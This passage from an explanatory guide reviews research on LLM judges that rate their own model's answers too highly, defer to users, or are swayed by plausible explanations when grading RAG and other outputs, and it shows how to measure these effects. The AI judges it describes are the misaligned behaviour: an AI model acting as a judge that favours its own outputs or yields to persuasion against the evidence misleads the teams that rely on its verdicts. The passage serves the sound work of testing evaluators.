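In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written which. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, while Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own above 18.8%.

Both judges favoured their own answers, but their win rates mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Opus looks extremely biased by win rate and Qwen modestly biased, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus's answers first by a wide margin and Qwen's last. Opus ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other seven judges did on average, and Qwen ranked its own 0.32 places higher.

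A less obvious version of the same mistake is to compare a judge's support for its own answers with its support for everyone else's. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four families of open models compare the families' answers in pairs. No judge graded answers it had written itself, so they were measuring preference for a family. They write the average support that judge *j* gives to family *c* as

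P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b(c) is the general strength of the family's answers and γ(j, c) is any extra support from that particular judge. The extra terms sum to zero across the four judges, and also across the four families. If a judge gives its own family an extra γ, the other three terms therefore average −γ/3. Comparing the judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which still contains the strength of the answers. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives 4/3 × γ, and the strength cancels out.

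| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Own family minus other families | Own judge minus other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased towards their own model's answers when judges are compared on the same answers. Without that comparison, the Qwen judge seems strongly biased and the Yi judge seems fair. Yi's answers were weak, which hid its judge's preference. Across the four families, the misleading score correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The corrected preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

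### Matching answers for quality

Another approach is to give the judge pairs of equally good answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

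Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders in 74.1% of pairs. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues had it compare equally good answers by other models, with one designated as the target. It picked the target in both orders 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own answers, at −22.9 points.

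This method depends on the scores used for matching. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so some of the "equal" pairs probably weren't equal. The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest. Because the choice of target is arbitrary, the baseline mainly measures how often the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. If a judge favours bullet points and its own answers contain more of them, that preference will still count as self-preference.

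The baseline also helps identify judges that only look neutral. Llama 3.2 3B had a self-preference of about zero, but it picked both its own answers and the targets in only 0.7% of pairs. Its choices almost always changed when the order of the answers changed, so it was mostly choosing by position.

One can also adjust for quality statistically. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human grades for 5,364 answers from nine models. In simplified form, their regression is

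judge's score = judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ (only if the answer is the judge's own)

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human grades, and γ measures how much it favours its own model's answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own model's answer 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

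In this study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-preference, and Llama 3 8B showed negative self-preference. The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the human grades. Chance-corrected agreement among the three annotators averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same grade in 81% of cases. When the human grades miss part of a real difference in quality, some of that difference ends up in γ.

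### Giving several judges the same answer

If several judges grade the same answer, its quality is the same for all of them, so nobody has to estimate it. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, applied this idea to retrieval-augmented answers. Each judge either flags an answer as containing an error or doesn't. With three judges, the difference for answer *a*, written by model *g*, is

Δ(a) = Y(g, a) − ½ × [Y(j, a) + Y(k, a)]

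where Y is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, *g* is the judge from the model that wrote the answer, and *j* and *k* are the other two judges. Suppose one model has written four bad answers:

| Answer | Own judge | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The average is (0 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = −0.25. The model's own judge flags 50% of the bad answers, which is 25 percentage points below the other two judges' average of 75%.

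That isn't yet evidence of self-preference, because the judge may miss just as many errors in other models' answers. If the three models write similar numbers of answers, each judge's general leniency cancels out of the overall average, because it counts once at full weight when the judge scores its own model and twice at half weight when it scores the other two. It remains in the figure for a single model.

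### Chen and colleagues' early study of passages

The first work on self-preference in RAG was about the passages. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite human-written passages while keeping the facts. The models then rated all the passages from 1 to 5 under two prompts. The ordinary prompt asked about quality, and the RAG prompt asked how suitable the passage was for answering a question. The table shows how much higher each model rated its own version than the human one:

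| Model | Question set | Ordinary prompt | RAG prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | +0.19 or less | +0.09 or less |
| GPT-3.5 | MS MARCO | +0.20 or less | +0.02 or less |
| Llama 2 70B | Natural Questions | +0.24 | +0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | MS MARCO | +0.37 | +0.23 |

The figures for GPT-3.5 are upper limits that cover its ratings of both models' versions. For its own versions alone, the preference fell from 0.13 to 0.07 on Natural Questions and from 0.13 to 0.02 on MS MARCO, and neither 0.07 nor 0.02 differs reliably from zero. Llama 2's preference shrank on MS MARCO but remained significant, and it more than doubled on Natural Questions. The abstract's statement that there is "no significant self-preference effect in RAG frameworks" is therefore too strong.

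Under the RAG prompt, Llama 2 also rated GPT-3.5's versions of the Natural Questions passages 0.44 points above the human ones, so most of its preference was for model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data from an earlier study, where models showed no detectable extra preference for their own text.

In another experiment, the models answered a question from two passages and reported which one they had used. They showed little preference for their own passages, and the order of the passages affected their choice more than who had written them. GPT-3.5 did prefer passages that it had written specifically to answer the question, choosing them 86% of the time on one set and 75% on the other, though each figure comes from only 100 passages.

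Both models are now very old, and neither experiment involved grading an answer. A model that chooses fairly which passages to read can still grade its own answers too leniently.

### Planted contradictions in Eval-Pair Matrix

Selvam and Ghosh did test the grading of answers. They took 300 questions with passages from GaRAGe, a RAG test set with human annotations, and had a model change one fact in each set of passages. In one set, the model changed the 2024 rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then answered the questions from the altered passages, and about half of their answers repeated the altered fact.

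The same three models judged every answer against the original passages. They weren't told which model had written each answer or that anyone had changed the passages. The main analysis uses the 275 questions whose alterations passed five checks, including a check that no trace of the original fact remained.

Recall here is how often a judge flagged an answer that contained the planted claim. On average, a model's own judge had a recall 0.5 percentage points lower than the other two judges (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). This result is compatible with no self-preference, and it makes an average loss of recall of more than about three points unlikely.

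The differences for individual models look larger. The GPT judge's recall on GPT's answers was 3.8 points lower than the other judges', the Grok judge's on Grok's answers was 3.7 points lower, and the Gemini judge's on Gemini's answers was 6.0 points higher. Selvam and Ghosh treat these figures as exploratory, and only Gemini's interval excludes zero. The full set of recalls suggests a simpler explanation than modesty on Gemini's part:

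| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Gemini caught more errors than the other judges in all three models' answers. On GPT's answers, its recall was 8.6 points higher than that of Grok, the other outside judge, and on Grok's answers it was 3.4 points higher than GPT's. These leads average 6.0 points, the same as Gemini's lead on its own answers. By the same calculation, the GPT and Grok judges were each about 3.0 points behind on other models' answers, which accounts for most of their shortfall on their own answers. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, less than one point of apparent self-preference remains for any of the three.

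### The ambiguous gap on other answers

The difference was clearer on answers that had avoided the planted claim. A model's own judge flagged these 4.3 points less often than the other judges did (interval −6.6 to −2.0). The own judge may have raised fewer false alarms or missed more real errors, because the judges had to flag any factual error and an answer that avoids the planted claim can still contain a different mistake.

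To find out which was happening, a person reviewed 25 flags on such answers. The judge had found a real error in 22 cases, the answer did contain the planted claim in two, and one case was unclear. None was a false alarm. In one answer, the model had attributed an accounting rule to the wrong US body.

Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the gap isn't evidence of leniency, because the judges were given a different question from the one used for the labels. The 25 cases alone don't establish this. If the other judges' additional flags were right, the model's own judge missed real errors, as a lenient judge would. However, the reviewer also checked 31 answers that a judge had left unflagged and found no missed errors. The review doesn't report separately on answers flagged by another judge but not by the model's own, which would settle the matter.

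Of the 209 disputed flags on answers without the planted claim, 176 involved refusals or answers that described the passages as contradictory. A refusal may have been sensible given the altered passages but look like a mistake to a judge reading the originals. When Selvam and Ghosh left out refusals, reports of contradictions and unrelated answers, the gap was zero, though very few answers without the planted claim remained. The models may simply have different standards for when to refuse, and a judge may accept a refusal that meets its own standard.

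### Stronger effects outside RAG

Ansari and colleagues' medical study found much more self-preference. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answers, when the most an answer can move is seven places. All eight judges favoured themselves, but by very different amounts:

| Judge | Rank of own answers, compared with other judges | Score for own answers (0–5), compared with other judges | Competing answers ranked below its own |
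|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places higher | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places higher | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places higher | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 places higher | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them higher. This can happen when a judge scores all models strictly. Comparing ranks avoids differences in strictness because every judge assigns the same eight ranks.

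Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the judges' preference for their own model's answers. On 200 questions, the preference averaged 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The judges must have been responding to something in the answers, such as their style, length or kind of evidence.

These judges had no retrieved passages to check, and the planned review by doctors is incomplete. A judge may therefore have correctly identified merits in its own answers that the other judges missed. That might explain one judge's result, but it is less likely to explain all eight.

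Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a checkable rubric doesn't remove self-preference. They measured how often each of 12 judges passed rubric items that an answer had objectively failed. Dividing a judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on unrelated models' answers gives 1 if there is no self-preference. Because both rates come from the same judge, its general leniency largely cancels out.

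On simple instructions such as "no commas", all but one ratio were above 1, though only two were statistically significant. On tests of computer code, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures would also have a ratio of 20.

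GPT-5's failures might also be harder to spot because it writes better code, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group. Difficulty explains some of the apparent self-preference, but it doesn't seem to explain all of GPT-5's.

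On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective rubrics, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other judges did, after an adjustment for its general leniency. That difference could change the ranking of two closely matched models.

### Favouritism or difficult questions

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most earlier studies mistook guessing for favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so its vote for its own wrong answer may be a guess. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much the vote changed.

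On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no self-preference. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5% of being the better answer, compared with 35.2% for other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and other models' 42.7%, a self-preference of 19.3 points.

The paper attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, leaving 10.4% above the baseline. The 89.6% matches a plain average of the relative reductions in self-preference across 50 combinations of model and task, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, and these offset cases where substantial bias remained. The figure is good evidence that older studies exaggerated self-preference, but a particular judge may have more than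 a tenth of the bias it seems to have. The larger Qwen models still clearly preferred their own answers on several tasks, and all the models tested are well behind today's flagship models.

### What could reconcile these results

Self-preference may differ between the tasks because some leave more to the judge's taste. A judge that ranks eight medical answers by overall quality has to weigh detail, caution and clarity, and it may share its own model's habits in all of these. Checking a figure in an answer against a passage requires much less judgement. Pombal and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading, and stronger on rubric items about communication than on items about accuracy.

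Judges may favour answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Familiarity would also explain why hiding names makes so little difference. However, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own answers than to predictability, so the cause is still unsettled.

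Taste can't easily explain GPT-5's results on code, where each test had a definite outcome. The model may instead have made the same mistake about what its program would do both when writing it and when judging it. But Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's, which suggests that repeated mistakes aren't the whole explanation.

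This possibility limits what Eval-Pair Matrix can establish about RAG. The main errors it tested came from altered passages, so a judge reading the originals had no particular reason to repeat them. If a model misreads a genuine passage, the same model may well misread it again as the judge. The near-zero result therefore applies to errors caused by bad source text, and self-preference could be larger for errors the model makes itself.

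Finally, results differ between models, even those from the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased against its own answers in Yang and colleagues' comparisons, while its successor, Sonnet 5, favoured its own in the medical study. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so the change of version may not explain the difference. Either way, a team can't assume that one model's result applies to another model or task.

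### A test for one's own judge

A team can measure self-preference with the labelled answers it already needs for choosing a judge, plus some answers from a second model:

1. Have the production model and at least one model from another family answer the same questions from the same passages. Keep the mistakes they make naturally, because planted errors may miss the problem.
2. Remove the models' names and have people label every answer.
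3. Have the candidate judge and at least two judges from other families grade every answer with the same rubric.
4. Compare the judges separately on bad answers, good answers and refusals.
5. Subtract the candidate's general leniency, using its verdicts on the other model's answers.

Suppose these are the results for bad answers. The average for the other judges excludes any judge from the family that wrote the answers.

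| | Production model's bad answers | Other model's bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate judge passes | 30% | 26% |
| Other judges pass, on average | 20% | 20% |
| Difference | +10 points | +6 points |

The candidate judge passes 10 percentage points more of its own model's bad answers than the other judges do. General leniency accounts for 6 of those points and self-preference for about 4. The leniency still matters, because the judge passes 30% of the production model's bad answers regardless of the cause.

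Small test sets can't detect an effect of this size. Selvam and Ghosh had about 457 answers with the planted claim, which gave a margin of error of about 2.2 points. With 100 bad answers, a similar comparison would have a margin of about 2.2 × √4.57 = 4.7 points, and subtracting the general leniency would widen it further. If the team can make only a few extra checks, it should have people check the answers that the candidate passed and another judge failed.

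### When to use a judge from another family

Using a judge from another model family matters most when a team is comparing systems built on different models. If one system uses GPT and the other uses Claude, a judge from either family could favour its own family's answers and change a close result, so the judge should come from a third family.

If two systems use the same model and differ only in their retrievers, self-preference should affect them about equally, so the comparison between them may be fair even if both scores are too high. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* relies on this assumption, using GPT-5.1 both to write and to judge all the answers. It also regraded 50 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 66% of the faithfulness scores were within 0.1 of GPT-5.1's.

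When checking live answers, using a judge from a different model family also gives some protection against the judge repeating the answering model's misreadings, often at no extra cost. But a judge from another family can still be biased. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges regrade 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models more than the voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was harder on Anthropic's models than the voters were. GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

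A second judge must also be accurate to be useful. On 23 pairs of systems where human judgments showed a clear winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right winner 22 times and got the same pair wrong, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree left conclusions for only eight pairs, and one of those conclusions was wrong.

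A team should compare the judges' error rates first and, if they are about equal, choose a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the answers. In Eval-Pair Matrix, the choice of judge mattered more than which model had written the answer. Gemini's average recall was about six points higher than that of the other two judges, while the average self-preference effect was half a point. Replacing an accurate judge with a weaker one to avoid such a small effect would let more bad answers through.

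## Testing whether a fluent explanation sways the judge

Many answering systems write an explanation along with the answer, and the judge sees both if a team pastes the whole output into its prompt. The explanation can help the judge by pointing to the sentence that shows whether the answer is right, but it can also make a wrong answer look right.

In the earlier kettle example, the passages did not support the claim that the refund would arrive within five working days. Suppose the system had added: "A kettle that has stopped working counts as a faulty appliance. The shop pays the postage on faulty goods, so the refund follows the usual five-day process." Most of this explanation is accurate, and it seems to settle the question, but the passages still contain nothing about when refunds arrive.

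### What sycophancy means here

Sycophancy originally meant deference to a person. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that models changed their answers to match what a user seemed to believe. A judge would be sycophantic in this sense if it passed the refund claim because it read in the prompt that the head of customer service agreed with the claim.

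People also call a judge sycophantic when it passes an answer because the explanation reads well, even though nobody has expressed an opinion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "plausibility capture" and distinguishes it from sycophancy because no user is applying pressure. A habit of approval learned in the judge's training would be a third problem.

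Deference and persuasion need different remedies. A team can prevent deference by keeping people's opinions out of the prompt, but a persuasive explanation can still sway the judge. Being persuaded isn't always a fault. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with legal decisions, points out that a judge is bad if they never respond to a compelling argument or always agree with the latest one. A team needs to know whether explanations help its judge tell good answers from bad ones or just make it pass more of both.

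### Deference to a user

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether models yield more to a user than to the same argument without one. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the experimenters paired each answer with a conflicting answer from another model. In one condition, a "user" replied to the model with the other answer and its full reasoning. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the more accurate one. The table shows how often models chose the other answer:

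| Model | Own answer right, user objects | Own answer right, side by side | Own answer wrong, user objects | Own answer wrong, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |

Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4o mini, gave way more often to the user. The side-by-side format also improved accuracy more. On average, the share of wrong answers the models corrected exceeded the share of right answers they abandoned by 24.6 percentage points side by side and 21.1 in conversation.

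Comparing two objections that contained no reasoning shows deference more clearly. The models switched answers 24.1% of the time when the objection was a formal request to assess an alternative answer, but 84.5% of the time when the user just asserted "The answer should be C". After the bare assertion, they abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers.

With the formal wording, the switching rate also rose with the amount of reasoning in the objection, from 24.1% with none to 43.3% with half and 56.1% with all of it. Some of this switching was justified, because models were more likely to switch when another model rated the objection's reasoning as better than the original. But they also abandoned 45.2% of their correct answers when the objection included full reasoning, compared with 16.4% when it included none.

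A RAG judge usually grades an answer in a single call, with no user to defer to. It can still show deference if the prompt includes a customer's approving reply or a developer's note that an answer is probably right, or if somebody disputes its verdict in the same conversation. For such disputes, Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting the disagreement as an evaluation task, so that the judge can compare the two positions without being told who holds which.

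### Explanations of factual answers

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how explanations affect judges when no user is involved. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection, 23.2% of them correctly. Ten judges then graded each answer twice, once on its own and once with Qwen's reasoning. The judges had no passages to consult and were told to give a verdict without writing any reasoning of their own.

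When Qwen3-8B was the judge, its pass rate rose from 57.8% to 88.0% once it could see the reasoning. The paper gives each judge's mistakes as shares of all answers, so they need converting into error rates. Wrong answers that Qwen passed rose from 38.2% to 65.8% of all answers. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, its false acceptance rate rose from 38.2/76.8 = 49.7% to 65.8/76.8 = 85.7%. The same conversion gives these rates for other judges:

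| Judge | False acceptance, answer only | False acceptance, with explanation | False rejection, answer only | False rejection, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 85.7% | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.1% | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 44.0% |

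The explanations made the weaker judges more lenient and the stronger ones stricter. GLM-4-Z1-32B had the lowest false acceptance rate of the ten judges when it saw only the answers, but that rate tripled when it saw the explanations.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can make some use of explanations as evidence. With explanations, Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but mainly because it rejected more answers in a set where most answers were wrong. If half of the answers had been right, its accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74% at the same error rates. DeepSeek's would still have risen, from 73% to 76%, so its improvement is more convincing.

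A lenient judge can also look accurate when most of the answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Showing the reasoning raised the model's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but accepting every answer would have scored 94%. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it.

Strong judges did much worse when a stronger model wrote the explanation. With answers and reasoning from DeepSeek V3.1 on Natural Questions, Claude's false acceptance rate rose from 11.6% to 63.1% and GPT-4o's from 17.2% to 87.3%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. For a team whose production model is about as strong as its judge, this result is more relevant than the one with Qwen's explanations.

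To test whether fluency was responsible, the experimenters inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen's reasoning, about topics such as the Earth's orbit and the boiling point of water. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when these sentences came first, but only to 39.2% when they came last. About 45% of the answers in this test were right, so GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the right answers when the sentences came first. The judges were clearly reacting to the explanation as well as the answer. But irrelevant sentences make reasoning look odd as well as less fluent, so the test can't isolate the effect of fluency.

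### Fixed answers and varied explanations in JUPE

The judges in that study had no evidence to check. Cai and colleagues gave theirs some, in the form of images. Their benchmark, JUPE, has a main set of 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that models often misread. GPT-5.4 mini wrote one answer to each, of which 96 were wrong and 84 right. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The answers stayed the same while the explanations changed:

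| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification, written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text that fitted any answer | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

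Ordinary explanations lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 to 13.8 points. Persuasive arguments, which drew on 41 techniques including flattery and threats, had no larger effect. The judges were swayed by specific reasons for the answer they were judging, not just by extra text, since generic text made them slightly stricter.

Explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had each called "definitely incorrect" when those answers came with a plausible explanation. Some of these reversals are noise, because the judges also accepted 10% of the same answers when they came with generic text.

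Overall accuracy fell from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The drop was less than two points because the judges also stopped rejecting many right answers, so a team that tracked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

### Separating leniency from ability

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, can show whether the explanations made the judges worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient. Suppose that a judge forms an impression of how correct each answer looks and accepts any answer above a certain threshold. Right answers tend to look better than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe the judge:

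d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and smaller shares are negative. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two groups. The threshold, c, is 0 when it lies halfway between them and negative when the judge leans towards acceptance. The average rejection rates in JUPE give:

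| | No explanation | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| z(wrong answers rejected) | z(42.4%) = −0.19 | z(28.6%) = −0.57 |
| z(right answers rejected) | z(23.3%) = −0.73 | z(11.7%) = −1.19 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Threshold, c | −0.46 | −0.88 |

The threshold dropped by 0.42, while discrimination barely changed. If only the threshold had moved, the judges would have rejected about 27% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, close to the actual rates. Cai and colleagues also calculated the changes for each judge separately. On average, the threshold dropped by 0.45 and discrimination rose by 0.09, with a 95% interval for the rise (−0.10 to +0.31) that includes zero.

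A lower threshold makes a system look better than it is. In JUPE, the average pass rate rose from 66.5% to 79.3% when the judges saw the reasoning, although the answers were the same and only 46.7% were right. A team that added explanations to its product could see its scores rise by about 13 points without any improvement in its answers.

The correction for a judge's errors also fails here if the error rates come from answers without explanations. Without explanations, the judges passed 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of right ones, so the corrected share of right answers would be (0.793 − 0.576) / (0.767 − 0.576) = 114%, which is impossible. In a less extreme case, the result might be wrong but believable.

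### Judges that resisted, and why

The averages hide large differences between judges. These are some of the results with and without the reasoning:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, answer only | Wrong answers rejected, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 63.5% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 34.4% | 22.6% | 21.4% |
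| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.6% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% | 2.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that rejected more wrong answers when they were given explanations. Pro responded to real explanations much as it did to generic text, so the arguments seem to have had little influence. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also improved with generic text, which suggests that the reasons given contributed little. A single answer changes one judge's rate by about a percentage point, so small differences in the table mean little. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, plain explanations lowered the share of wrong answers that Luna rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%.

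An explanation can make a judge more accurate overall but worse at catching errors. With an explanation, Gemma 3 27B rejected fewer than a tenth of the right answers, down from a third, so its accuracy rose even though it passed more wrong answers.

The judges ran with their built-in reasoning off or at its lowest setting, which probably made them easier to mislead. Cai and colleagues had kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended reasoning, yet without that reasoning it got only 58.9% of them right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowest setting was "low", while the other Gemini models ran at "minimal", so Pro may have resisted the explanations partly because it reasoned more. Even when six open models reasoned before giving one of the four verdicts, explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100, compared with about 14 without reasoning.

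Persuasive explanations also sometimes misled the judges on questions they could usually answer themselves. On a set of easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly. They rejected 84% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and about 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

### Warnings in the prompt

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. They tested five versions on ten judges with persuasive explanations:

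| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |

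Warning the judges about the explanation had almost no effect. Asking them to be conservative recovered 6 of the 16 points lost, but most of that gain came from two small Gemma models, which improved by about 22 points each. The other eight judges improved by an average of 2 points. One of the Gemma models, Gemma 3 12B, also went from rejecting 9.8% of right answers to rejecting 24.8%, so the instruction had mostly raised its acceptance threshold again.

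Leaving the explanation out was much more effective at catching wrong answers than any of these instructions. It also costs less.

### Whether this applies to judges with passages

Neither study gave its judges retrieved text. JUPE is closer to RAG because its judges had evidence, in the form of images, and it shows that a fluent explanation can still sway a judge that has the evidence. When the experimenters replaced the images with blank ones, discrimination fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, so the judges did use the images.

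But the judges in JUPE were poor at reading the images, with a discrimination of 0.54. A judge checking a date against a short passage should do much better, which would limit the damage. Suppose its discrimination is 3 and its threshold starts at 0, so that it accepts 6.7% of bad answers. If explanations lower the threshold by 0.42, as they did in JUPE, it will accept 14.0%. The increase is 7 points instead of 14, but about twice as many bad answers get through. It is unknown whether explanations would shift the threshold as much when the evidence is text.

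Research on the wording of claims gives some reason for optimism. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models check claims against tables and figures from scientific papers, before and after the claims were reworded. Most models' accuracy did not drop significantly. Making claims more fluent had little effect, and making them sound more convincing did not generally make models more likely to accept false ones.

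A more cautious tone did raise the probability that a model would accept a false claim, by 2 to 9 points. This may be partly reasonable, since "about 9.4%" commits the writer to less than "9.4%". Together with the failure of rhetoric in JUPE, these results suggest that specific reasons that seem to support an answer mislead judges more than polished wording does.

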